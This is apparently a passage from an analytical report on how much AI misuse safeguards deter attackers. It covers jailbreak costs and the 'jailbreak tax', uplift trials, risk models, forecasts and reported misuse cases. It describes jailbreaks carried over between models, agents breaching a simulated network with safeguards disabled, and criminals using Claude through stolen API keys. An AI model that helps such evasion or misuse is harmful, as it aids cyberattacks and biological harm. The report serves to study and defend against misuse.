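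The standard is based on what other developers have achieved, not on what attackers can spend. A criminal group, or even a skilled individual, could therefore still afford to break a model that meets it. FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. Even this minimum takes time to reach, since the two strongest models relied on more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

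Gleave is fairly optimistic that developers can go further. For most of a decade he believed that attackers would keep the advantage, but he now thinks defenders have it in preventing detailed help over long conversations, because an attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. Anthropic, whose model did well in his test, sponsored the podcast episode, though his new view goes against the position he had argued for years. He is less hopeful about cyber misuse, where harmful requests can look almost the same as ordinary programming.

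Even if every US developer met the standard, attackers could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Gleave said that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Sometimes attackers don't need to search for a new jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

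Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 didn't require a jailbreak for offensive cyber work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its US counterpart found the model helped develop exploits without resistance, though it was much less capable at this than the leading US models. Attackers for whom Kimi K3 is capable enough pay almost nothing to get past its safeguards, so raising the cost of jailbreaking the leading models can hinder only attackers who need a more capable model.

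## Experiments on what attackers gain from AI help

Developers need to know both how much it costs to evade a safeguard and how much the AI's help would then benefit an attacker, which is called uplift. The price of a jailbreak measures only the cost of evasion. An attacker who spends $5,000 on instructions that were already on the internet has wasted the money, but the same amount may be well spent if it buys the missing step in a long project.

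The size of the uplift depends on what the attacker would use otherwise. Suppose a novice has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous procedure with a leading model, 9 percent with an open-weight model and 7 percent with a search engine. The leading model adds three percentage points over the search engine but only one over the open-weight model. If the novice can use the open-weight model, safeguards on the leading model can lower the novice's chance of success by at most one point. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is often unclear whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, for instance from an internet search.

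In cybersecurity, free open-weight models are improving quickly. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In its 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed by six to ten months. They can also be much cheaper to run. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that leading models made later in 2026.

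### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the physical work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in summer 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

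Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial approximates what a novice would gain after getting past the classifiers, but leaves out the effort of doing so. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

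| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core completion rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core completion rate forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The result for the core tasks is much less certain than it looks from the two percentages. Only nine novices finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. If AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Even for a rise to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent.

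Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For someone with a 20 percent chance of completing a task without AI, that means about 28 percent with it, though anything from 15 to 52 percent is plausible. The model gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses far more of the evidence.

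Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it finished the cell task about six days sooner. An attacker with a year, rather than eight weeks, might be able to turn faster progress into a finished product.

The participants' experience suggests why the benefit wasn't larger. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate as participants without it. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think the models were less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced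 that it would have helped them.

Experts might gain more, since they can recognize a wrong answer and know what to ask next. That would strengthen the objection that safeguards stop the wrong people. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but all of their participants were close to beginners, so the comparison is weak evidence about trained scientists.

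A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and connect the separate tasks into one project. The trial didn't include these stages, and AI might help with them more or less than it did with the laboratory work. On the other hand, an attacker could study at home or ask someone for help, which participants couldn't do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

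The models have also changed since the trial. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific tools make fewer errors in analyzing sequences, one of the main weaknesses of the models they tested. Classifiers that blocked mid-2025 models from helping novices would probably have denied them a modest benefit. To learn whether that is still true, someone would have to repeat the trial with current models, preferably with a third group using open-weight models to show how much more the leading models help.

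### An AI agent in a simulated company network

In cybersecurity, AI agents can do the work themselves, so the user's manual skill matters much less. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to follow. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

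AISI gave the agents no login credentials and told them only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the number of successful runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports the times and costs.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
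|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | no success | no success |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so these figures don't include the time or money needed to evade them. They also leave out the work of choosing a target, getting into its network from outside and using whatever the agent finds.

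A configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the agents access to internal systems from the start, as if they had already broken through the outer defenses. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations rely on.

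Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concluded that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or avoid a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK companies' networks on their own.

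AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A success without human help suggests that a novice could gain a lot, because the agent supplies most of the technical skill. An expert could gain even more by correcting the agent's mistakes, and Help Net Security reports that AISI expects human guidance could improve the results. Researchers would need a trial like Hong and colleagues' to compare these gains, in which some novices and some experts attack a network with the model while others use only the tools they already have.

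Still, if the best freely available model is no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, access to either version of Astra could make the difference between failure and success on a network like this one. Safeguards would then withhold a lot of uplift from attackers. They would withhold less on poorly protected networks, where weaker models can already get far. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027, after which an attacker would have little reason to pay for a jailbreak of Astra.

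How much an evasion cost deters attackers depends on how much access is worth to them. Suppose a criminal using GPT-6.2 Astra expects to earn an average of $5,000 per network, after allowing for failures and all expenses except the $168 running cost and the jailbreak. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 and can be used to attack 50 networks before OpenAI fixes it, it adds $200 to the cost of each attack, and the criminal still makes $4,632 per network. Unless OpenAI fixed the jailbreak sooner, safeguards would have to raise its price above $241,600 to remove the profit.

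If an open-weight model would earn the same criminal $4,500 per network after running costs, GPT-6.2 Astra would be worth only $332 more per attack. The criminal would then have to use the jailbreak on at least 31 networks to recover the $10,000. If OpenAI fixed the jailbreak before then, the criminal would earn more with the open-weight model, so the safeguards would have made the jailbreak a bad investment but prevented little of the crime.

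### Worse answers after a jailbreak

The ETH Zurich experiment that Gleave described, in which jailbroken models gave less accurate answers, was the work of Nikolić and colleagues. They call the loss of quality the jailbreak tax and define it as

(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards

If a model normally gets 90 percent of questions right but only 45 percent after a jailbreak, the tax is 50 percent. The calculation includes only attempts in which the jailbreak got an answer, so refusals don't count as wrong answers.

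Dangerous instructions are hard to grade for accuracy, and comparing a jailbroken model's answers with those of an unrestricted model requires access to one. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse math problems or multiple-choice biology questions, then tried eight kinds of jailbreak. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote math problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse. They compared its accuracy on these problems with its accuracy on similar ones about harmless things such as unicorns.

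The loss ranged from almost nothing for some jailbreaks of the Llama models to the 92 percent that Gleave cited. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26 percent, even though some of the jailbreaks got answers more than 99 percent of the time. How often a jailbreak worked was therefore a poor guide to how useful its answers were. Losses didn't reliably shrink with larger Llama models or grow with harder math problems.

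A small loss per answer can matter a lot in a long project. If a project needs ten independent answers and each is 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 60 percent. A jailbreak tax of 26 percent reduces that chance to 3 percent. This assumes the attacker can't detect and correct mistakes. Someone writing malicious software can often run it to see whether it works, while a novice in a laboratory may not discover an error for weeks, and may not know what caused it. The jailbreak tax is therefore likely to hinder biological novices more than skilled programmers.

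Attackers who can compare several jailbreaks will choose one that does little damage to the quality of the model's help, so the largest measured losses overstate the protection. Neither the newer Anthropic research that Gleave cited nor AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol showed much loss, so the loss may also have shrunk since Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024. A developer would have to measure the loss on its own model before counting on it for protection. An attacker can also get useful help without a jailbreak, and so without this loss, by asking about parts of a project that look harmless on their own.

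## Models and forecasts of how much misuse added cost prevents

Red-team hours show how much work safeguards add for an attacker, and uplift trials show what the attacker gains by getting past them. To estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent, a developer also needs to know how many people will try to misuse the model and how long each will keep trying. The May 2025 paper *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* combines all four quantities in an "uplift model". AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one way to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that society has become better at resisting attacks.

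### How the uplift model works

The model starts with a person who spends time t on an attempt at large-scale harm and has a chance p(t) of succeeding. People differ in how much time they will invest, and f(t) describes how those times are distributed. Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of t gives the average chance of success per attempt. The expected damage per year is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

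where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from each success. If there are 20 attempts a year, the average chance of success is 1 percent and each success does $10 billion of damage, R is $2 billion a year.

The developer needs three versions of p(t). In p_none, the developer hasn't released the model, in p_pre it has released the model without safeguards, and in p_post it has released the model with them. Uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk without any release:

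U = aD ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

The paper's equation for the risk without the model has p_pre as a misprint; under the paper's definitions, it should be p_none. Anyone using the printed equation would subtract the risk of the unprotected model, so AI would appear to reduce risk whenever a safeguard worked at all.

Specialists estimate p_none, f(t), a and D by judgment, and tests of the model's capabilities help them estimate p_pre. The developer then gets p_post by shifting the p_pre curve:

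p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per month to an unprotected model, so r/Q is the time needed to make r requests. E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered. According to the equation, evading safeguards delays an attacker but doesn't change the chance of success from a given set of answers. For example, someone who makes 100 requests a month might have a 5 percent chance of success after 300 requests, or three months. If evading the safeguards takes two months in total, they reach 5 percent after five months.

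How much safeguards slow a patient attacker depends heavily on how E(r) grows with the number of requests. A universal jailbreak that takes two months to find and then works every time moves the whole curve two months to the right, so someone with a year to spend still has ten useful months. Narrow jailbreaks take time at every request. If each one takes about seven hours, or a hundredth of a month, someone who needs 100 requests per month of project work spends as long on evasion as on the project. The project then takes twice as long, so a year of work achieves only what six months would have achieved without safeguards.

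### Measuring an evasion-cost curve

The developer estimates E(r) with a red team. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the project, and each red-teamer tries to get as many answered as possible. The developer scores every answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with the unprotected model's answer. The developer then plots each red-teamer's successes against the time they spent to get their evasion-cost curve, combines the curves, and extends the trend beyond the end of the test.

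Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend too little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a second team tries to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use. If a red-teamer takes 40 hours to get ten answers and would have lost three accounts that each take ten hours to replace, the time on the curve is 70 hours.

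Repairs create a similar difficulty. In the paper's example, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against any jailbreak it has found. A novice can use only a few answers a day, but a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list before the next repair. During the test, the developer therefore repairs the safeguards after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

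Red-teamers in the test should take less time than a typical novice would. They can take the requests in any order, while someone carrying out a real project needs particular answers at particular stages. They are also more skilled than most novices and can search the internet or black markets for jailbreaks. But the developer still has to extrapolate from a much shorter test to a year-long project, and a few dozen red-teamers may miss a weakness that one of millions of users finds.

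### A worked example

In the following invented example, most attackers give up quickly and a few are very patient. Safeguards add two months to any project that uses the model.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
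| 12 months | 5% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Average per attempt | | 0.445% | 3.4% | 1.22% |

People with only one month can't get past the safeguards in time, so they do no better than they would without the model. Those with three months lose two of them to the safeguards, so they have the same chance of success as someone who uses an unprotected model for one month. Those with 12 months have ten left, which is enough for a 13 percent chance.

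Subtracting the average chance of success without the model gives an uplift of 2.955 percentage points per attempt with no safeguards and 0.775 points with them. The safeguards remove 74 percent of the uplift but reduce the total chance of success by only 64 percent, because some attackers would have succeeded without the model. The misprinted equation would give the protected model an uplift of −2.18 points.

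The most patient 5 percent of attackers account for 17 percent of the uplift before safeguards and 52 percent afterward. A longer delay would stop the other attackers more effectively than these patient ones. To remove their uplift completely, the safeguards would have to delay them by nine months, because three months with the unprotected model gives them the same 5 percent chance of success as a year without it.

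The result depends heavily on the number of patient attackers, which is one of the hardest quantities to estimate. If 10 percent of attackers had 12 months and 65 percent had one month, the same safeguards would remove 65 percent of the uplift, and the attackers with 12 months would account for 68 percent of the remaining uplift. Even a developer that measured the two-month delay perfectly could therefore badly misjudge how much harm it prevents.

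### What happens when a universal jailbreak appears

Safeguards that pass testing before release can fail suddenly afterward. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a simulation of the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the protected model immediately becomes as useful to attackers as an unprotected one. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and the simulation tracks how many succeed each day.

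When a jailbreak appears, people partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the unprotected rate. In the worked example, someone with three months to spend has a 2 percent chance of succeeding with safeguards and a 5 percent chance without them. If the jailbreak appears after the first month, the chance is about 3.6 percent, assuming it rises steadily between the points in the table. Only people who begin after the jailbreak appears get its full benefit, and they still need time to finish.

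For this reason, risk rises over several months before leveling off. With the paper's example settings, it takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. The developer promises to fix the problem within one month of seeing risk head toward that threshold, either by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the model. That leaves the developer two months to notice the jailbreak.

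The paper calls the one-month repair period arbitrary, and the three-month period depends on estimates of how long attackers work and how quickly they make progress. The printed pseudo-code also seems to contain a mistake, because it adds a person's progress before the jailbreak to a later total that already includes it. A person's 1 percent chance of success would become 2 percent as soon as the jailbreak appeared. If the simulation ran this way, it overstated the risk, and reaching the threshold might take longer than three months.

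Other simplifications make the estimate too reassuring. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack, though a widely publicized one might. It also uses the uplift model's assumption that novices can use only a fixed number of answers per day. Someone with a universal jailbreak could instead collect several hundred answers in a weekend and work from them for months. Fixing the jailbreak four weeks later would not stop that person, even if it stopped everyone who came afterward.

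### Testing the assumptions

The uplift model covers only novices, and the safety case depends on a separate claim that the AI can't raise risk above the threshold by helping anyone else. If that claim is wrong, the uplift model can leave out much of the risk. Suppose ten capable groups join 100 of the attackers from the worked example. Each group has a 20 percent chance of success without AI, 30 percent with an AI that has no safeguards, and 29 percent with one that has them. AI then adds 3.955 expected successes without safeguards and 1.675 with them. The safeguards remove 58 percent of the uplift, compared with 74 percent when the ten groups are left out, and those groups account for more than half of the uplift that remains.

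The model also treats attempts as independent. This assumption doesn't change the average number of successes, which is 0.2 for twenty attempts with a 1 percent chance each. If the attempts are independent, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one success. If they all rely on the same jailbreak and succeed or fail together, there is a 1 percent chance of 20 successes at once. Twenty simultaneous attacks could overwhelm hospitals or investigators and do more than 20 times the damage of one. Sharing a jailbreak also reduces later users' evasion time, so a developer that used the first user's time for everyone would underestimate the risk.

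The worked example also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed. An unprotected model might attract people who would never have tried without it. If it doubled the number of attempts and safeguards prevented this increase, the uplift would fall from 6.355 to 0.775 points per original attempt, or by 88 percent. Assuming a fixed number therefore understates the benefit of safeguards if they also discourage people from starting.

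Attackers may also respond to safeguards by switching to another model, which the equations don't allow for. The specialists can partly correct for this by including other available AI in p_none. Suppose a freely downloadable model gives the three groups in the worked example chances of 1, 3 and 10 percent. The protected model is then worth the effort only for the most patient attackers. Safeguards reduce its uplift from 1.45 points to 0.15. That is a 90 percent reduction, compared with 74 percent before, but the safeguards now prevent only 1.3 successes per 100 attempts instead of 2.18. The percentage rises because there is less uplift to remove. As alternatives to its model improve, a developer that reports only the percentage can therefore make its safeguards seem more useful.

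The most limiting assumption is that there will be enough time to respond. The model defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work, which is reasonable for making a pathogen but not for many cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours in its fastest run through AISI's simulated company network. A developer that needed a month to respond would be far too late, and even daily repairs might not help. The paper recognizes that its safety case is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and leaves fast attacks for future work.

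The model also assumes that AI and safeguards affect risk only through time. In practice, evasion can use up money, expose the attacker to the police or produce worse answers. A developer could convert some of these effects into time, as the test does with bans, but an arrest ends a project rather than delaying it. The paper calls its model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Its numbers are most useful for finding which inputs affect the results most, as the worked example does with the share of patient attackers.

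### Forecasts of biological risk with and without safeguards

Since nobody has data on AI-assisted epidemics, researchers have asked experts to forecast how likely they are. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, and how it would change if AI reached certain abilities or governments and companies adopted protective measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

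| Assumption about AI | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but protective measures are in place | 0.4% |

Compared with the 0.3 percent baseline, the influenza scenario adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the protective measures remove 0.85 of those points, or about 89 percent. This calculation is approximate because different experts may give the median answer to different questions, so the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median expert's view of the difference.

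The bigger problem is that the 0.4 percent forecast covers several measures at once. Experts assumed that the leading models would have safeguards against jailbreaks, that their developers would have to keep the models from being downloaded, and that major economies would require synthetic DNA companies to check their customers and orders. DNA screening could stop someone who had got past every safeguard on the AI, so the forecast can't show how much raising evasion costs would reduce the risk. The combined forecast could be 0.4 percent whether AI safeguards alone lowered the risk to 0.5 percent or only to 1.1 percent.

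Experts were also wrong about how soon AI would have some of these abilities. Most expected no model to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast is right, the relevant risk for an unprotected model is closer to 1.5 percent than to 0.3 percent. But the experts may have misjudged how much passing the test would help an attacker, just as they misjudged how quickly AI would pass it.

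The laboratory trial with 153 novices gave some evidence on the second question. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, before and after they learned the trial's results. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast that 40 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16 percent, and the actual result was about 5 percent.

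Before seeing the results, the median participant put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again afterward, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. This survey counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage as well as those that kill 100,000 people, including outbreaks from laboratory accidents, which safeguards against deliberate misuse would do little to prevent.

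Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded compared with 5 percent without it, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7 percent. If half of all participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 percent. But the forecasters predicted that only 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. If those predictions are right, safeguards that keep novices from getting laboratory help would prevent little harm this decade. However, similar forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the virology test. The two errors were in opposite directions, and repeating the trial with current models would help resolve the question more than another survey would.

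### Building a biological forecast from its parts

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the risk from lone attackers and very small groups into six parts, which shows reasons that a single forecast of an epidemic would leave out. It estimates how many people have each level of training, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, and what share of those could also overcome practical obstacles such as obtaining DNA and avoiding the police. It then estimates how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

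His main scenario has two conditions. A trial would have to find that AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus within three months, and a panel of security experts would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The estimates are for a world without new protective measures:

| Quantity | Current baseline | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
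| Science and engineering graduates able to make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training able to make one | 20% | 40% |
| People capable of carrying out the whole project | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The risk rises only sevenfold while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, because most of the newly capable people aren't biologists, and Righetti thinks they are less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack. He does assume that AI makes science and engineering graduates twice as likely to try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year. The uplift model leaves out this effect on the number of attempts.

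Safeguards that prevented three-quarters of the increase would avoid about 9,000 expected deaths per year. This figure is an average over many possible years, nearly all without such an epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 per year. By those estimates, the same safeguards would avoid 4,500 expected deaths per year.

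The uncertainty in Righetti's estimate is much larger than the difference between his estimate and those of his reviewers. His 90 percent interval for the annual risk with AI assistance runs from 0.15 percent to about 13 percent, so its lower end is the same as his central estimate without AI. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many trained biologists become radicalized, which no test of an AI model can measure. The agreement with the expert surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti helped write the first survey and used some of its data to check his own figures.

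As with attempted attacks, a decade without an epidemic would be weak evidence about the annual risk. The chance of such a decade is 98.5 percent if the annual risk is 0.15 percent, and still 90 percent if the risk is 1 percent. A developer therefore has to decide how much protection is worth paying for while estimates of the risk still differ about sevenfold.

### Models of AI-enabled cyberattack

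Cyberattacks are common enough to provide better data, and they vary enough that one model can't cover them all. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by top state operators. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal information or install malicious software. The researchers, led by Malcolm Murray of the nonprofit SaferAI, calculate expected annual losses in each scenario as

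attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This is close to the uplift model's aD ∫ p(t)f(t) dt, but has no separate curve for the time an attacker invests. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into necessary steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, and multiply the chances of completing each step given that the previous one succeeded. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance, the attack succeeds 33 percent of the time. Raising every step to 90 percent gives 59 percent, so modest help at each step can greatly increase the overall chance of success.

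They first estimated losses with little or no use of AI, then asked how each part of the formula would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity tests. Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each estimate, the nine gave a best guess, a plausible range and a confidence level, then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. A computer program drew thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total losses.

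This takes so much expert time that the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce estimates for all the scenarios, instructing it to answer as five kinds of cybersecurity expert. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. For ransomware, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. Most results for the other eight scenarios therefore depend on a method that seems to produce low estimates in the one scenario where a comparison is possible.

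With AI at its October 2025 level, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing, and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason given in the simulated experts' responses was that AI tools could mislead capable attackers or slow them down. Part of the decrease probably came from the method. Some of the original estimates included a small chance of very large losses, and Claude often replaced these with narrower ranges, which lowered the average even when the best guess hardly changed.

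Neither the least skilled nor the most skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI across the scenarios. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of successful attacks on small businesses much more than on large ones. In the infrastructure disruption scenarios, it drew more new attackers to large targets than to small ones, although successful attacks rose more for small targets. A safeguard that mostly stops unskilled attackers could therefore prevent a large share of the added losses in one scenario and a small share in another.

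The study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, so it estimates how much added harm safeguards might prevent rather than how much they do prevent. Its formula could also be used to estimate the effect of safeguards. Suppose AI raises the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the chance of success by 50 percent each, and the damage per success by 20 percent. Total losses are then about four times the original level. If safeguards halve each of these increases, losses are a little over twice the original level. The safeguards prevent 62 percent of the added losses, which is more than half because the four factors are multiplied together.

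To replace these invented figures, a developer would need to know how making safeguards harder to evade would change each part of the formula. Bans may mainly reduce attempts, while classifiers that block requests for help with software flaws may reduce the chance of success. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests a suitable structure by modeling phishing with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it. In this example, the volume of AI-enabled phishing depends on which AI tools are available and how well existing filters detect the messages. A developer could add the time or money needed for a jailbreak as another influence on availability and see how far the estimated losses fall.

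Murray and colleagues call their figures illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Data on failed attacks are scarce because criminals and their victims have little reason to publish them, and criminals change their methods faster than researchers can update the models. In the human experts' ransomware estimates, a few extreme possibilities also pull the average above the middle half of the distribution, so the average alone is more alarming than most of the individual estimates.

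Predictions about common cybercrime, unlike forecasts of epidemics, can be checked against events within a year or two. If a model predicts that phishing losses will double and they rise by only 10%, researchers can check whether there were fewer attackers than expected, fewer attempts, or a lower success rate. Developers' records of blocked requests and banned accounts would help researchers estimate how much of the difference was due to safeguards.

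## What reported cases show about low-skill and criminal misuse

AI developers investigate misuse of their own services and publish some of their findings, which give a partial view of how attackers respond when a model refuses to help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including those of a lone political hacker, extortionists, a fraudulent dating business and a missile workshop in Yemen. A Cambridge study of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram adds evidence that doesn't depend on a company noticing the misuse.

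### A lone hacker with stolen access

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used Claude to attack European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. Claude helped the attacker exploit a previously undocumented flaw in website software and build a search engine for stolen personal data. The attacker then put the search engine online, where users could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

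Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level hacktivist into an advanced threat. Anthropic documents the targets and the stolen data, but the attacker's own skill is harder to judge because the tools combine Claude's work with the attacker's. Anthropic also claims that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an inference because nobody saw the same person try it without AI.

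The attacker ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which are credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The customers paid for the attacker's use of Claude, and their legitimate requests helped hide the malicious ones. Requiring a deposit or an identity check would have done little to stop this, because the customers would already have passed it. Anthropic mentions no refusals and doesn't explain how it discovered the campaign, so outsiders can't tell whether refusal training or classifiers slowed the attacker.

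### Extortion and fraud

Anthropic also banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to release it. Anthropic describes them as advanced attackers who used Claude to work faster, often without understanding the networks they had broken into, and it again reports no refusals. After breaching one software provider, the attackers extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

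The affiliates used one stolen API key for about three weeks. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban after three weeks can prevent later attacks, but it can't undo a theft that has already happened.

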